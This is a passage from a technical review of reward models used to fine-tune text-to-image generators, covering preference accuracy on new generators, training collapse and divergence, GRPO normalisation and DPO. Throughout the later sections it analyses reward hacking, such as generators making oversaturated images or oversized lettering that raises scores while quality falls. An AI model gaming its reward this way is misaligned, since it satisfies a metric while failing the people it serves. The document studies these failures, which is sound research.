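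HPS v2 had about five times as much training data, but Wu and colleagues also froze the early layers of their backbone, which they call common practice with limited data. They trained for 4,000 updates with 128 comparisons each, or 512,000 comparisons in total, which is less than one pass through the training set. They chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy on the HPD v2 test set, so the reported 83.3% is somewhat optimistic.

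Ma and colleagues trained every parameter of HPSv3 on 1.5 million pairs for two epochs. This fits the idea that training on more data requires less protection against overfitting, although the backbone and learning rate also differed.

More recent work suggests that the tuning problems were partly due to the older backbones and training methods. Su and colleagues describe their set-up as deliberately simple, with default settings. They froze the image-processing part of the network and trained the last nine layers of the language part on three passes through ImageReward's comparisons. The resulting model was slightly more accurate than ImageReward, so a dataset of this size doesn't always require a long search for settings.

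Researchers still take extra precautions when they have only a few thousand examples. In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model from 5,007 generated images, each paired with one correct prompt and four to seven altered ones, such as a prompt with the wrong colour or number of objects. They scored each prompt by how much of it was still right. They used an image generator as the backbone and worried that training on so small a dataset would pull it too far from what it had learned, so they froze its original weights, trained small added components, and kept part of the generator's own training loss. They stopped when accuracy on held-out examples levelled off. Their labels came from how the prompts were constructed rather than from human judgments, so a preference dataset of this size would probably be noisier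 and easier to overfit.

Adding data later can cause a different problem, because a reward model may lose what it learned from the old comparisons while it learns from the new ones. The training method in *HPSv3++* checks each update against a batch of old data. If the update would make the model worse on that batch, the method removes the conflicting part:

$$g_{\text{new}}\;\to\;g_{\text{new}}-\frac{g_{\text{new}}\cdot g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{old}}$$

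Here $g_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{old}}$ are the loss gradients on the new and old comparisons. After this stage, accuracy had risen on new images and fallen by only about one point on the old test set.

### Good accuracy on old images, poor judgement of new ones

Developers usually measure a reward model's preference accuracy on comparisons they set aside from the training data. Those comparisons involve the same generators, the same kinds of prompt and often the same annotators. Developers can use this accuracy to detect memorisation, but not to determine how the reward model will judge images from a different generator.

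Shortcuts are a particular risk when the two images in a pair come from different generators. The better generator usually makes sharper images and also follows the prompt more closely, so a reward model can pick many winners by sharpness alone, both in training and in the held-out test. When all the images come from one modern generator, they are all sharp, and sharpness no longer identifies the better image. This happens in GRPO, which compares several images that the same generator made for one prompt.

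Results on HPD v2, where the two images in every pair come from different sources, show signs of such shortcuts. The Aesthetic Score Predictor, which scores an image without using the prompt, picks the preferred image 76.8% of the time on the HPD v2 test set. ImageReward, which does use the prompt, picks it 74.0% of the time.

Ma and colleagues tested several reward models on both HPD v2 and HPDv3, which includes newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. The two test sets also differ in difficulty, so the useful comparison is between models in the same column.

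| Reward model | Accuracy on HPD v2's test set | Accuracy on HPDv3's test set |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 83.3% | 65.3% |
| MPS | 83.5% | 64.3% |
| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% |

HPSv3 is only 2.1 points ahead of HPS v2 on the older images but 11.6 points ahead on the newer ones. Some of the larger lead comes from training HPSv3 on data from the same annotation project that produced the test.

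Newer training images alone don't explain the lead. When Ma and colleagues trained CLIP on HPSv3's data, it scored 63.5% on the newer test set, below the 65.3% scored by HPS v2, which uses the same version of CLIP but learned only from older images. Ma and colleagues used the same training settings for every backbone, and those settings may not have suited CLIP. Even so, new comparisons apparently help much more when the backbone can represent the differences between the images.

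Older reward models also have trouble ranking newer generators. ImageReward's average scores put six generators available in 2023 in the same order as human judges did. But in Ma and colleagues' test of 11 generators, most of them newer, ImageReward's ranking had a correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for HPS v2 and 0.94 for HPSv3. HPS v2 gave identical scores to three of the strongest generators.

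HPSv3 soon fell behind too. *HPSv3++* tested the original model and a version with a newer backbone on images from Qwen-Image, a generator missing from HPSv3's training data. Human annotators had compared images that Qwen-Image made for the same prompt, judging how attractive they were and how well they followed the prompt. The newer version was slightly more accurate than the original on the familiar HPDv3 test set, at 77.6% against 76.9%. On the Qwen-Image comparisons it was less accurate, at 67.2% against 74.5% for attractiveness and 67.4% against 73.3% for following the prompt. Choosing between the two by HPDv3 accuracy alone would therefore have favored the model that was worse at judging the new generator.

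Even the original version's score of 73% to 75% probably overstates its accuracy. Before making the test set, the developers discarded every label that both HPSv3 and a second AI judge disagreed with. This removed about 29% of the attractiveness labels and 34% of the prompt-following labels, all of which would have counted as errors for HPSv3. If the test pairs are typical of the remaining labels, HPSv3 agreed with about 53% of the original attractiveness labels and 48% of the original prompt-following labels, both close to chance. Some of the discarded labels were surely human mistakes, but HPSv3 was evidently much less accurate at comparing images from one strong generator than its results on HPDv3 suggest.

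A reward model's scores can also vary less on unfamiliar images. Within groups of images for the same prompt, HPSv3's scores had an average standard deviation of 3.53 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images were in its training data, and 2.79 for Qwen-Image. After training on comparisons of Qwen-Image's output, the figure for Qwen-Image doubled to 5.63, while the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5 hardly changed. Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in language models, where reward models' scores varied more on outputs from the model that had supplied their comparisons.

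The standard deviation of HPSv3's scores also fell, from 1.07 to 0.82, while a generator was training on them. This is weaker evidence of a failing reward model, because the generator's images were becoming more alike at the same time.

Su and colleagues found a weakness in reward models that affects both old and new images. They gave the models an image with two descriptions, only one of which was correct. When the descriptions differed in where objects were, ImageReward scored the correct one higher 52.0% of the time on one benchmark, PickScore 50.6% and HPS v2 50.0%. These results are at or barely above chance, although all three models predict human preferences well above chance.

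Training on preferences can even damage this ability. Su and colleagues' backbone scored 91.2% on the same benchmark before training and 73.2% after training on ImageReward's comparisons. When they added 37,444 pairs, each with one image and two descriptions, to the training data, the score was 92.2%. Preference accuracy was 66.3% with or without the extra pairs, so the usual test didn't show that the model trained without them had become much worse at judging spatial relations. The damage appeared early in training, which suggests that overfitting was not the main cause.

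Reward models also learn to reward superficial features. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* that HPS v2 gives higher scores to reddish tones, PickScore to purple images and ImageReward to overexposed areas. They attribute these biases partly to training data from outdated generators and annotation criteria that were too limited. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes similar problems in a newer generator trained on a mixture of rewards. Among 205 failures, the recurring faults were unrequested or garbled text and photographic images for prompts that specified another style.

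HPS v2 and PickScore each learned from more than half a million comparisons, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain their colour preferences. If annotators tended to choose redder images because the better generator happened to make them, more pairs from the same generators would strengthen the association. Pairs that differ in colour but are otherwise equally good would weaken it, and a few thousand of them could help more than another half million ordinary pairs.

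## What happens when image generators are trained on learned rewards

Preference accuracy measures how well a reward model judges existing images, but training leads a generator to make new ones, so researchers also need to check what happens to the generator. In published training runs, quality sometimes falls from one round to the next, training sometimes diverges, and quite often the reward score rises while the images get worse. Most of the learned rewards in these runs were ImageReward, PickScore or HPS v2, each fitted to more than 100,000 comparisons, so these failures happened even with large preference datasets.

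### Collapse over repeated rounds

Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageReward's scores with four methods: their own ReFL, dataset filtering, reward weighting, and RAFT. Dataset filtering trains on real and generated images together and labels the bad ones "Weird image". Reward weighting multiplies each image's training loss by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on its score. RAFT generates images, trains on the best-scoring ones, and repeats this with the new generator. The methods used training sets of 20,000 samples, with the same learning rate and batch size. People then ranked the resulting images for 466 prompts from real users and 90 prompts designed to be difficult.

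| Method | Win rate against the untrained generator, real prompts | Win rate, difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | 58.8% | 58.5% |
| Dataset filtering | 55.2% | 51.7% |
| Reward weighting | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| RAFT, first round | 49.9% | 42.3% |
| RAFT, second round | 30.9% | 33.0% |
| RAFT, third round | 21.0% | 26.2% |

If each prompt counts as one comparison, the standard error on the real prompts is about 2.3 points, much smaller than either ReFL's improvement or RAFT's decline. When people compared RAFT's rounds directly, they preferred the third-round images to the first-round images only 13% of the time.

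Repeated selection can quickly make a rare flaw common. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a flaw that the reward model overrates, and a program keeps the highest-scoring of every ten images. After one round, about 1% of the images it keeps will have the flaw, which does little visible harm. If the retrained generator produces flawed images at that rate, the second round raises the share to about 10% and the third to 63%.

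Xu and colleagues attribute RAFT's decline to overfitting and add that a generator can't always make good training images for difficult prompts. It isn't clear from the human win rates alone whether ImageReward's scores were still rising in the later rounds. If they were, the decline was due to overoptimisation, but if they were falling, the generator was probably degrading from training on its own output. Either way, ReFL improved the same generator with the same reward model, so the training method made a large difference.

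ReFL was unstable when it relied on the last denoising step alone, and Xu and colleagues stabilized it without collecting more comparisons. To choose a range of steps to use instead, they estimated the finished image at each of 40 steps and scored the estimates. All the scores were low up to step 15, but good and bad images had clearly different scores from about step 30, so they chose the last ten steps. They also filled half of each training batch with ordinary captioned images to prevent rapid overfitting.

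### Divergence with many prompts

Policy gradient methods can fail in a more obvious way, with the reward itself falling. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *PRDP* that earlier experiments used few prompts, about 200 for DPOK (Fan and colleagues) and about 400 for DDPO (Black and colleagues). They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO on 45 prompts of the form "A painting of a deer", then on more than 100,000 varied prompts from HPD v2. They also tested their own method, PRDP, scoring the same number of images per epoch. The table gives average scores on prompts from the training set.

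| Reward model | Training prompts | Untrained | DDPO | PRDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 | 45 | 0.2855 | 0.3398 | 0.3471 |
| HPS v2 | Over 100,000 | 0.2685 | 0.2464 | 0.3175 |
| PickScore | 45 | 0.2179 | 0.2664 | 0.2700 |
| PickScore | Over 100,000 | 0.2092 | 0.2032 | 0.2424 |

After the large runs, DDPO's images had little to do with the prompt, and some were meaningless noise. A shortage of preference comparisons can't explain this, because DDPO worked with the same reward models in the small runs, and PRDP used them to improve the generator on the large set of prompts.

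Deng, Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was the loss of per-prompt normalisation. A policy gradient makes an image more likely in proportion to its reward. HPS v2's scores are all positive, so without adjustment, training would make every image more likely, including the bad ones. Training programs therefore subtract an average from the scores first, and the choice of average matters because some prompts lead to higher scores than others. For example, paintings of deer might score well and pictures of two trains badly.

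| Image | Score | Score minus the batch's average | Score minus the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better deer | 0.36 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Worse deer | 0.34 | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| Better trains | 0.26 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Worse trains | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

With the batch's average, the update makes both deer paintings more likely and both train pictures less likely, even though only one picture in each pair is worth imitating. Using the prompt's own average instead makes the better picture in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. Finally, dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's scores, here 0.01, gives relative scores of +1 and −1.

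Using the batch's average doesn't bias the update. For any quantity $b(c)$ that depends only on the prompt,

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x\mid c)\big]=b(c)\,\nabla_\theta\!\int\!\pi_\theta(x\mid c)\,dx=0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. With enough images for each prompt, the unwanted pushes would cancel out. With only a few, they remain as noise, and in the example 96% of the variance in the scores comes from the difference between the two prompts.

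DDPO avoids the problem by keeping a record of recent scores for each prompt. With 512 images per epoch and 45 prompts, it gets about 11 new scores per prompt every epoch. With 100,000 prompts, each one comes up only about once every 200 epochs, and by then the generator has changed and the old scores are out of date. With that many prompts, DDPO rarely has enough scores for any one of them, so it falls back on the average for the whole batch.

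To test this explanation, Deng, Wang and colleagues turned off per-prompt normalisation in the run with 45 prompts, and training became unstable there too. They still call their explanation of the large-scale failure a conjecture. A stronger test would restore normalisation in the large run by generating several images per prompt at once, as GRPO does, and check whether DDPO recovers. Policy gradients can work with many prompts. Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' method converged when trained on about 1.5 million, though it also mixed in the generator's original training loss for stability.

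PRDP removes the effect of the prompt in another way. For two images $a$ and $b$ made for the same prompt, the ideal generator satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(b\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid c)}=\frac{r(c,a)-r(c,b)}{\beta}$$

PRDP trains the generator to make the two sides equal, using the probabilities of the whole denoising path. Anything that raises both images' scores by the same amount cancels out on the right side. PRDP also limits the size of each update, as PPO does. Without this limit, both DDPO and PRDP were unstable even on 45 prompts, and PRDP's images soon turned to noise.

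### Scores that rise while the images get worse

Overoptimisation is harder to detect because the reward curve looks normal. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that oversaturated colours and other visual faults appear late in training.

In early examples, the rewards had an obvious gap. In 2023, Black and colleagues rewarded a generator when a vision–language model found the requested number of animals in its images. The generator began to produce lettering that resembled the number, and the vision–language model accepted it. Deng, Wang and colleagues later used DDPO without a KL penalty to train a generator on the scores of an aesthetic predictor. After 250 epochs, the generator made similar pictures whatever animal the prompt named. The same happened when they used PRDP with a weak penalty, but with a strong penalty the aesthetic score rose and the generator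 still drew the right animals. More human ratings would not have fixed this reward, because the predictor has no access to the prompt.

Methods that follow the reward model's gradient directly can reach this stage quickly. In *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025), Kang, Lee and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic predictor with three random seeds. ReFL and DRaFT reached high aesthetic scores, but their images matched the prompts much less well and became much less varied. DDPO never reached comparable aesthetic scores. This fits Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues' suspicion that access to the reward's gradient makes overoptimisation more likely. However, DDPO may have kept its images varied partly because it had changed the generator less. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) proposes using gradients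 from a smoothed version of the reward model as a remedy.

A reward learned from human choices can make images worse even when it takes the prompt into account. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far. It trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, which generates an image token by token, as a language model generates text. It compared HPS v2 with Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects, and with ORM, a vision–language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt. Most runs lasted about 3,000 steps.

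Training the one-billion-parameter generator with HPS v2 as the reward raised its HPS and aesthetic scores, but its images matched their prompts less well. Their colours became vivid and then unrealistic, and shortly after 1,200 steps the measurements began to collapse. Training on the object detector or the ORM instead raised scores for matching the prompt, but lowered scores for human preference and image quality and made the scenes simpler. Combining HPS v2 with the detector gave steadier but smaller improvements, and the images were still oversaturated.

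All the rewards also led to structural faults, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. GPT-4o then rated the realism of images from each version on a separate set of prompts.

| Reward used in training | Realism, one billion parameters | Realism, seven billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.547 |
| HPS v2 | 0.452 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.410 | 0.517 |
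| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 |
| HPS v2 and Grounding DINO | 0.481 | 0.570 |

All four rewards made the small generator's images more realistic, despite their flaws. With the large generator, HPS v2 and the object detector each lowered realism when used alone, although HPS v2 raised the aesthetic rating from 0.553 to 0.653. Realism likely fell because the large generator was already better, so a flawed reward had less to improve and more to damage. If so, a reward model that improved an older generator may damage a newer, better one.

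Hong and colleagues also tested whether reward models can detect such faults. They collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, with a visible fault in only one image of each pair. HPS v2 gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is within the range of chance. ImageReward reached 68%, counting ties as half, although Xu and colleagues had trained it on about a fifth as many comparisons. The two models also have different backbones and learned from different images, so the number of comparisons may not explain the gap. HPS v2 evidently didn't learn to penalise these faults from its 645,000 training comparisons. A vision–language model reached 80% with an instruction that Hong and colleagues had tuned on about 200 labelled images, and adding the instructed model as a second reward raised realism in every run.

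Stopping early would have avoided the collapse at 1,200 steps, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) points out that early stopping does not remove the causes of reward hacking. A team also needs to know when to stop, and the standard checks can miss the right moment.

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev with HPS v2 as the reward, using 5,000 prompts and eight images per prompt. The images became oversaturated. On a separate test of 600 prompts, judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8, and the score for producing the requested style fell from 83.9 to 75.2. But the average scores from three scoring models not used in training rose: ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62, and the aesthetic predictor from 6.13 to 6.20.

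A team that relied on those three models would have concluded that training had worked. All three learned from human judgements, and ImageReward and PickScore used images from generators of the same period as those used for HPS v2. They may therefore share some of HPS v2's errors. When a paper reports that scores from independent reward models also rose, this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems.

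*DenseGRPO* (Deng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more successful runs with a learned reward. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore and measured the results on other prompts. With ordinary Flow-GRPO, every measure not used as the reward improved. ImageReward's score rose from 0.87 to 1.28, the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.92, and DeQA, a model that rates technical image quality, from 4.07 to 4.22. The paper's own method raised PickScore from Flow-GRPO's 23.31 to 24.64 on the test prompts for this task. It also raised ImageReward and the aesthetic score further, but DeQA fell to 4.06, just below its level before this training. Deng, Yan and colleagues acknowledge slight reward hacking in some of their tasks. Over the range they tested, optimising PickScore more strongly reduced technical quality somewhat, but the generator did not collapse.

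### How normalisation treats near-equal scores

The normalisation that keeps policy gradients stable may also encourage reward hacking. Reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images of the same prompt, so the group standard deviation that GRPO divides by, $\sigma_r$, is very small. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that this turns trivial gaps into strong training signals, an effect they call "illusory advantage". They treat $\sigma_r$ as a constant, take it outside the gradient, and conclude that the update size is proportional to $1/\sigma_r$.

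That conclusion overstates the effect. When the scores bunch together, the gaps between them shrink along with $\sigma_r$, so the update stays the same size. This is still a problem if the remaining differences no longer reflect quality.

Suppose the error in a reward model's scores has a standard deviation of 0.5. In a group of images whose true quality has a standard deviation of 1, 80% of the variance in the scores reflects true quality. If the images are more alike and the standard deviation of true quality is only 0.1, the share falls to 4%. GRPO still gives both groups relative scores of the same typical size.

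If the errors were random, most would cancel out over many groups, but a consistent bias would not. For example, a reward model might give slightly higher scores to saturated images. When a group has one excellent image and several poor ones, the generator still learns to imitate the excellent one. When the images are all equally good, it learns to imitate the more saturated ones, which pushes it in the same direction every time. Groups like this may become more common as training goes on, because the images for each prompt tend to grow more alike.

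A shortage of comparisons could make this worse by increasing the reward model's errors, so that real differences in quality account for less of the variance in a group's scores. But Wang, Li and colleagues saw oversaturation even with HPS v2, which had one of the largest training sets then available. They also trained FLUX.1-dev on UnifiedReward, a vision–language model fine-tuned to score images, and the pictures shifted towards an unnaturally dark style while the score kept rising.

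Their explanation has gained some acceptance. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026), for example, also links illusory advantages to reward hacking. But Flow-GRPO's code complicates the explanation. According to *CANDOR* (2026), the code subtracts each group's own average but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A group whose scores are five times closer together than another's therefore gets relative scores that are five times smaller. Groups with nearly equal scores then have little influence unless scores are close together throughout the batch. If Wang, Li and colleagues ran this code unchanged, the magnification of small score differences within single groups can't have caused the oversaturation in their HPS v2 run.

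The method in *Pref-GRPO* doesn't remove the magnification either. A judge compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight images and a consistent judge, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. Normalising them gives relative scores from about −1.5 to 1.5, whether the images differ greatly or hardly at all. The method does stop a few large score gaps from dominating a group.

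The new method nevertheless scored 69.5 on the 600-prompt test, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores and 61.3 for the untrained generator. The oversaturated and dark styles didn't appear. But the new method changed the judge as well as the form of the reward. It used a version of UnifiedReward that reasons about two images side by side, and a better judge could account for much of the improvement.

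Another proposed cause is a fault in Flow-GRPO's clipping, which is supposed to remove the incentive for overly large updates. The survey credits a method called GRPO-Guard with the first systematic diagnosis of this fault. When clipping fails, the generator can move further from its starting point than intended, which makes any error in the reward more harmful. A team could fix the fault without changing the reward model or its data.

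### Reward hacking without human judgements

Some of the clearest cases of reward hacking involve rewards based on rules rather than human choices. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on two such rewards. The first uses a text recognition program to compare the lettering in an image with the words in the prompt. The second, GenEval, checks whether the image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

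The text recognition score rose from 0.58 to 0.87 after 160 steps and to 0.95 after 400, partly because the generator made the letters very large and turned them to face the viewer, which makes them easier for the text recognition program to read. In one image, a banner replaced most of the map that the prompt had asked for. The program also scored some images too low, including one that received only 0.50 because its correctly spelled text was slanted.

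Wang, Chen and colleagues asked 21 people to choose among four versions of the generator on 20 sets of images, which gave 420 votes on each question. The fourth version came from their method, GDRO, which ranks images made before training begins and so needs no new rollouts.

| Version | Text recognition score | Votes for best match to the prompt | Votes for best quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.58 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
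| GDRO | 0.87 | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, 160 steps | 0.87 | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, 400 steps | 0.95 | 9.5% | 8.1% |

The remaining votes were for a tie between the trained versions. On text accuracy, 83% of votes were for a tie, so people hardly noticed any benefit from raising the score from 0.87 to 0.95. But the version with the highest score received the fewest votes for quality. The two versions with a score of 0.87 also differed greatly in quality, so a team can't tell from the reward alone how much training has damaged quality.

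Training on GenEval had a similar effect. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.89, but the images lost detail and came to look like flat drawings. GenEval's prompts name only a few objects and their properties, as in "a photo of two trains", so a bare background does not lower the score.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tracked this damage automatically by multiplying each reward by a measure based on UnifiedReward's ratings. For text, the corrected score rose from 0.449 to 0.548 after 160 steps, then fell to 0.481 after 400. For GenEval, it peaked at about 100 GPU-hours, although the uncorrected reward kept rising. They warn that the correction is only approximate. UnifiedReward can give high ratings to unnaturally dark images, as the *Pref-GRPO* runs showed, so it could miss some kinds of damage.

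*DenseGRPO* reports Flow-GRPO runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that allow a rough comparison between a rule, GenEval, and a reward learned from people, PickScore. Training on GenEval lowered the aesthetic score from 5.39 to 5.25 and DeQA's quality rating from 4.07 to 4.01, while training on PickScore raised both. The aesthetic score may share PickScore's biases, but the learned reward still did less damage here than the rule, even with a weaker KL penalty. PickScore rates the whole image, whereas GenEval checks only a few facts about it.

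Reward hacking can occur without a shortage of human data, because it also affects rule-based rewards, which don't depend on how many comparisons have been collected. It happens when a reward leaves out something people care about and the generator is trained enough to exploit the omission. A small preference dataset can produce such a reward. So can a predictor that isn't given the prompt, a text recognition program, or a large dataset in which annotators rarely compared images that differed only in a particular fault.

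### What would isolate the effect of scarce comparisons

None of these runs varied only the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Differences between HPS v2, PickScore and ImageReward can't isolate the effect of that number, because the three also differ in their backbones, images and annotators.

An experiment in *DenseGRPO* comes closest, since it varied the accuracy of the reward without changing the reward model. The method gives every denoising step its own reward. To find the value of a half-finished image, the program completes it without adding randomness and asks PickScore to score the result. The reward for a step is the change in this value:

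$$\Delta R_t=R_{t-1}-R_t$$

Completing the image in a single step is quick but inaccurate, and the result looks unlike the finished pictures in PickScore's training data. Training with rewards estimated this way worked less well than ordinary Flow-GRPO, which gives every generation step the same final score. Completing the image with all the remaining generation steps worked best. Twenty training steps then took 19 GPU-hours instead of 11, but the more accurate reward still gave better results for the same computing time.

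So a less accurate reward can make training less effective, as the theory predicts. Here the generator improved less, which is a different problem from DDPO's divergence. The reward was also inaccurate because the images were unfamiliar, not because the dataset was small, and these two causes may not have the same effect.

A direct test would take fairly little compute. Xu and colleagues fitted versions of ImageReward to smaller datasets but trained generators only with the full model. A team could fit one backbone to random subsets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons from the same dataset, then train the same generator on each reward with three random seeds. The 160-step Flow-GRPO run in *GDRO* took about 60 GPU-hours, so nine runs of that length would take about 540, roughly a third of what Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues used for one run.

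Human judgements would probably cost more. To see where quality peaks, the team could compare five checkpoints from each run with the untrained generator, collecting 500 judgements per checkpoint. The total would be 22,500 judgements, about a sixth as many as were collected for ImageReward, and each win rate would have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. The team should also compare checkpoints at equal KL divergence, because otherwise a reward model that only changes the generator faster would look more harmful.

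Such an experiment could detect a large loss of quality but would reveal much less about divergence. If scarce comparisons raised the share of failed runs from 10% to 30%, all three runs would still succeed about a third of the time. The team would need dozens of runs for each dataset size to detect that difference reliably.

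## Training with and without a reward model on the same preferences

If errors in the reward model cause the training problems, training without one should help. Researchers can test this with DPO, which trains the generator directly on the comparisons. A fair test would give both methods the same human preferences, but most published tests for image generators do not.

### From the RLHF objective to DPO

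Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO for language models in 2023. Their derivation starts from the ideal generator, the exact solution of the RLHF objective. If $Z(c)$ is the number that makes its probabilities add up to 1, then

$$\pi^*(x\mid c)=\frac{1}{Z(c)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\,e^{\,r(c,x)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two generators:

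$$r(c,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(x\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\log Z(c)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(c)$ cancels. This is convenient, because computing $Z(c)$ would mean summing over every possible image. Replacing the ideal generator with the one in training gives the loss for one comparison:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^w\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^w\mid c)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x^l\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x^l\mid c)}\right)$$

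This is the ordinary reward-model loss with $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score, so DPO still fits a reward to the comparisons, but the reward is implicit in the generator. If training doubles the probability of the preferred image and halves that of the rejected one, the gap between their implicit rewards is $\beta\log 4$. The predicted probability that people choose the preferred image is then 80% with $\beta=1$, but only 53% with $\beta=0.1$. With a small $\beta$, the generator has to change much more to fit the same choices.

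When comparisons are scarce, DPO's implicit reward can become overconfident, just as a separate reward model can. In RLHF, a team can stop training the reward model early and then choose the KL penalty for the generator. DPO fits the reward by training the generator itself, so overfitting the comparisons directly changes the images.

### Diffusion-DPO and its training data

DPO needs the probability of a finished image, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model. Wallace and colleagues' Diffusion-DPO (2023) uses the probability of the whole denoising path instead. As Kang and colleagues explain, it then applies an inequality that reduces the loss to one random step, and replaces the path the generator would have taken with ordinary added noise. Let $e_\theta$ and $e_{\text{ref}}$ be the squared errors of the two generators when they predict that noise. The loss becomes

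$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(-B\big[(e_\theta^w-e_{\text{ref}}^w)-(e_\theta^l-e_{\text{ref}}^l)\big]\Big)$$

where $B$ combines $\beta$ with the number of steps. The loss falls when the generator's error on the preferred image, measured against the original generator's, drops below its error on the rejected image.

This greatly reduces the computation needed for training. Each comparison takes four passes, since both generators process both images, plus gradient calculations for two of those passes. If each gradient calculation takes as much computation as one to two passes, the total is equivalent to six to eight passes. One prompt in Liu and colleagues' GRPO set-up takes as much computation as about 150 to 160 comparisons here. Hardly any of the reduction comes from dropping the reward model, because scoring was a tiny part of the GRPO computation.

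However, Diffusion-DPO doesn't reduce the need for human labels. It was trained on the 851,293 comparisons in Pick-a-Pic v2 that remain after removing ties, according to *Bridging SFT and DPO for Diffusion Model Alignment with Self-Sampling Preference Optimization* (2024). That is more than six times the size of ImageReward's dataset. *Linear-DPO* (2026) also uses this set and describes it as standard in previous work. Even with this much data, *Bridging SFT and DPO* uses a very small learning rate for its own method, partly to avoid overfitting.

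Diffusion-DPO gives solid improvements on Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) compares Diffusion-DPO with the generator before fine-tuning and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains only on preferred images. The table shows average ImageReward scores on three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Untrained SDXL | Supervised fine-tuning | Diffusion-DPO |
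|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| HPS v2 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| PartiPrompts | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Aesthetic scores hardly changed. ImageReward was trained on other annotators' preferences, so its higher scores are better evidence of improvement than a rise in PickScore, which was trained on an earlier version of the same dataset.

The source of the images also affects DPO. *Diffusion-RPO* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning greatly improved Stable Diffusion 1.5 but made SDXL worse. It attributes this partly to Pick-a-Pic's images, which are better than the older generator's output but worse than SDXL's. When an older generator improves after training on Pick-a-Pic's comparisons, some of the improvement may come from imitating better images rather than learning what people prefer.

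### D3PO and its human labels

Yang and colleagues adapted DPO to denoising differently in their method, D3PO. Applying DPO to a whole denoising path would mean keeping the intermediate results of 20 to 50 noisy images in memory. They put the cost at about 6 GB per image, even when training only small added components, so 20 steps would need about 120 GB. D3PO trains on one step at a time instead, which let them use GPUs with 32 GB each. The loss for a step is

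$$\ell_t=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,c)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t,c)}\right)$$

People can judge only the finished images, so D3PO assumes that every step towards the preferred image was better than the corresponding step towards the rejected one. One human choice therefore gives 20 training examples. They don't contain 20 times as much information, because they all repeat the same judgement and some of them are probably wrong.

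Yang and colleagues tested D3PO on three tasks with labels from people.

| Task | Labels | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer deformed hands | 5 rounds of 1,000 images | Not stated |
| Safer images | 10 rounds of 1,000 images | One, plus one checker |
| Better match to the prompt | 10 rounds of 4,000 comparisons | 16 |

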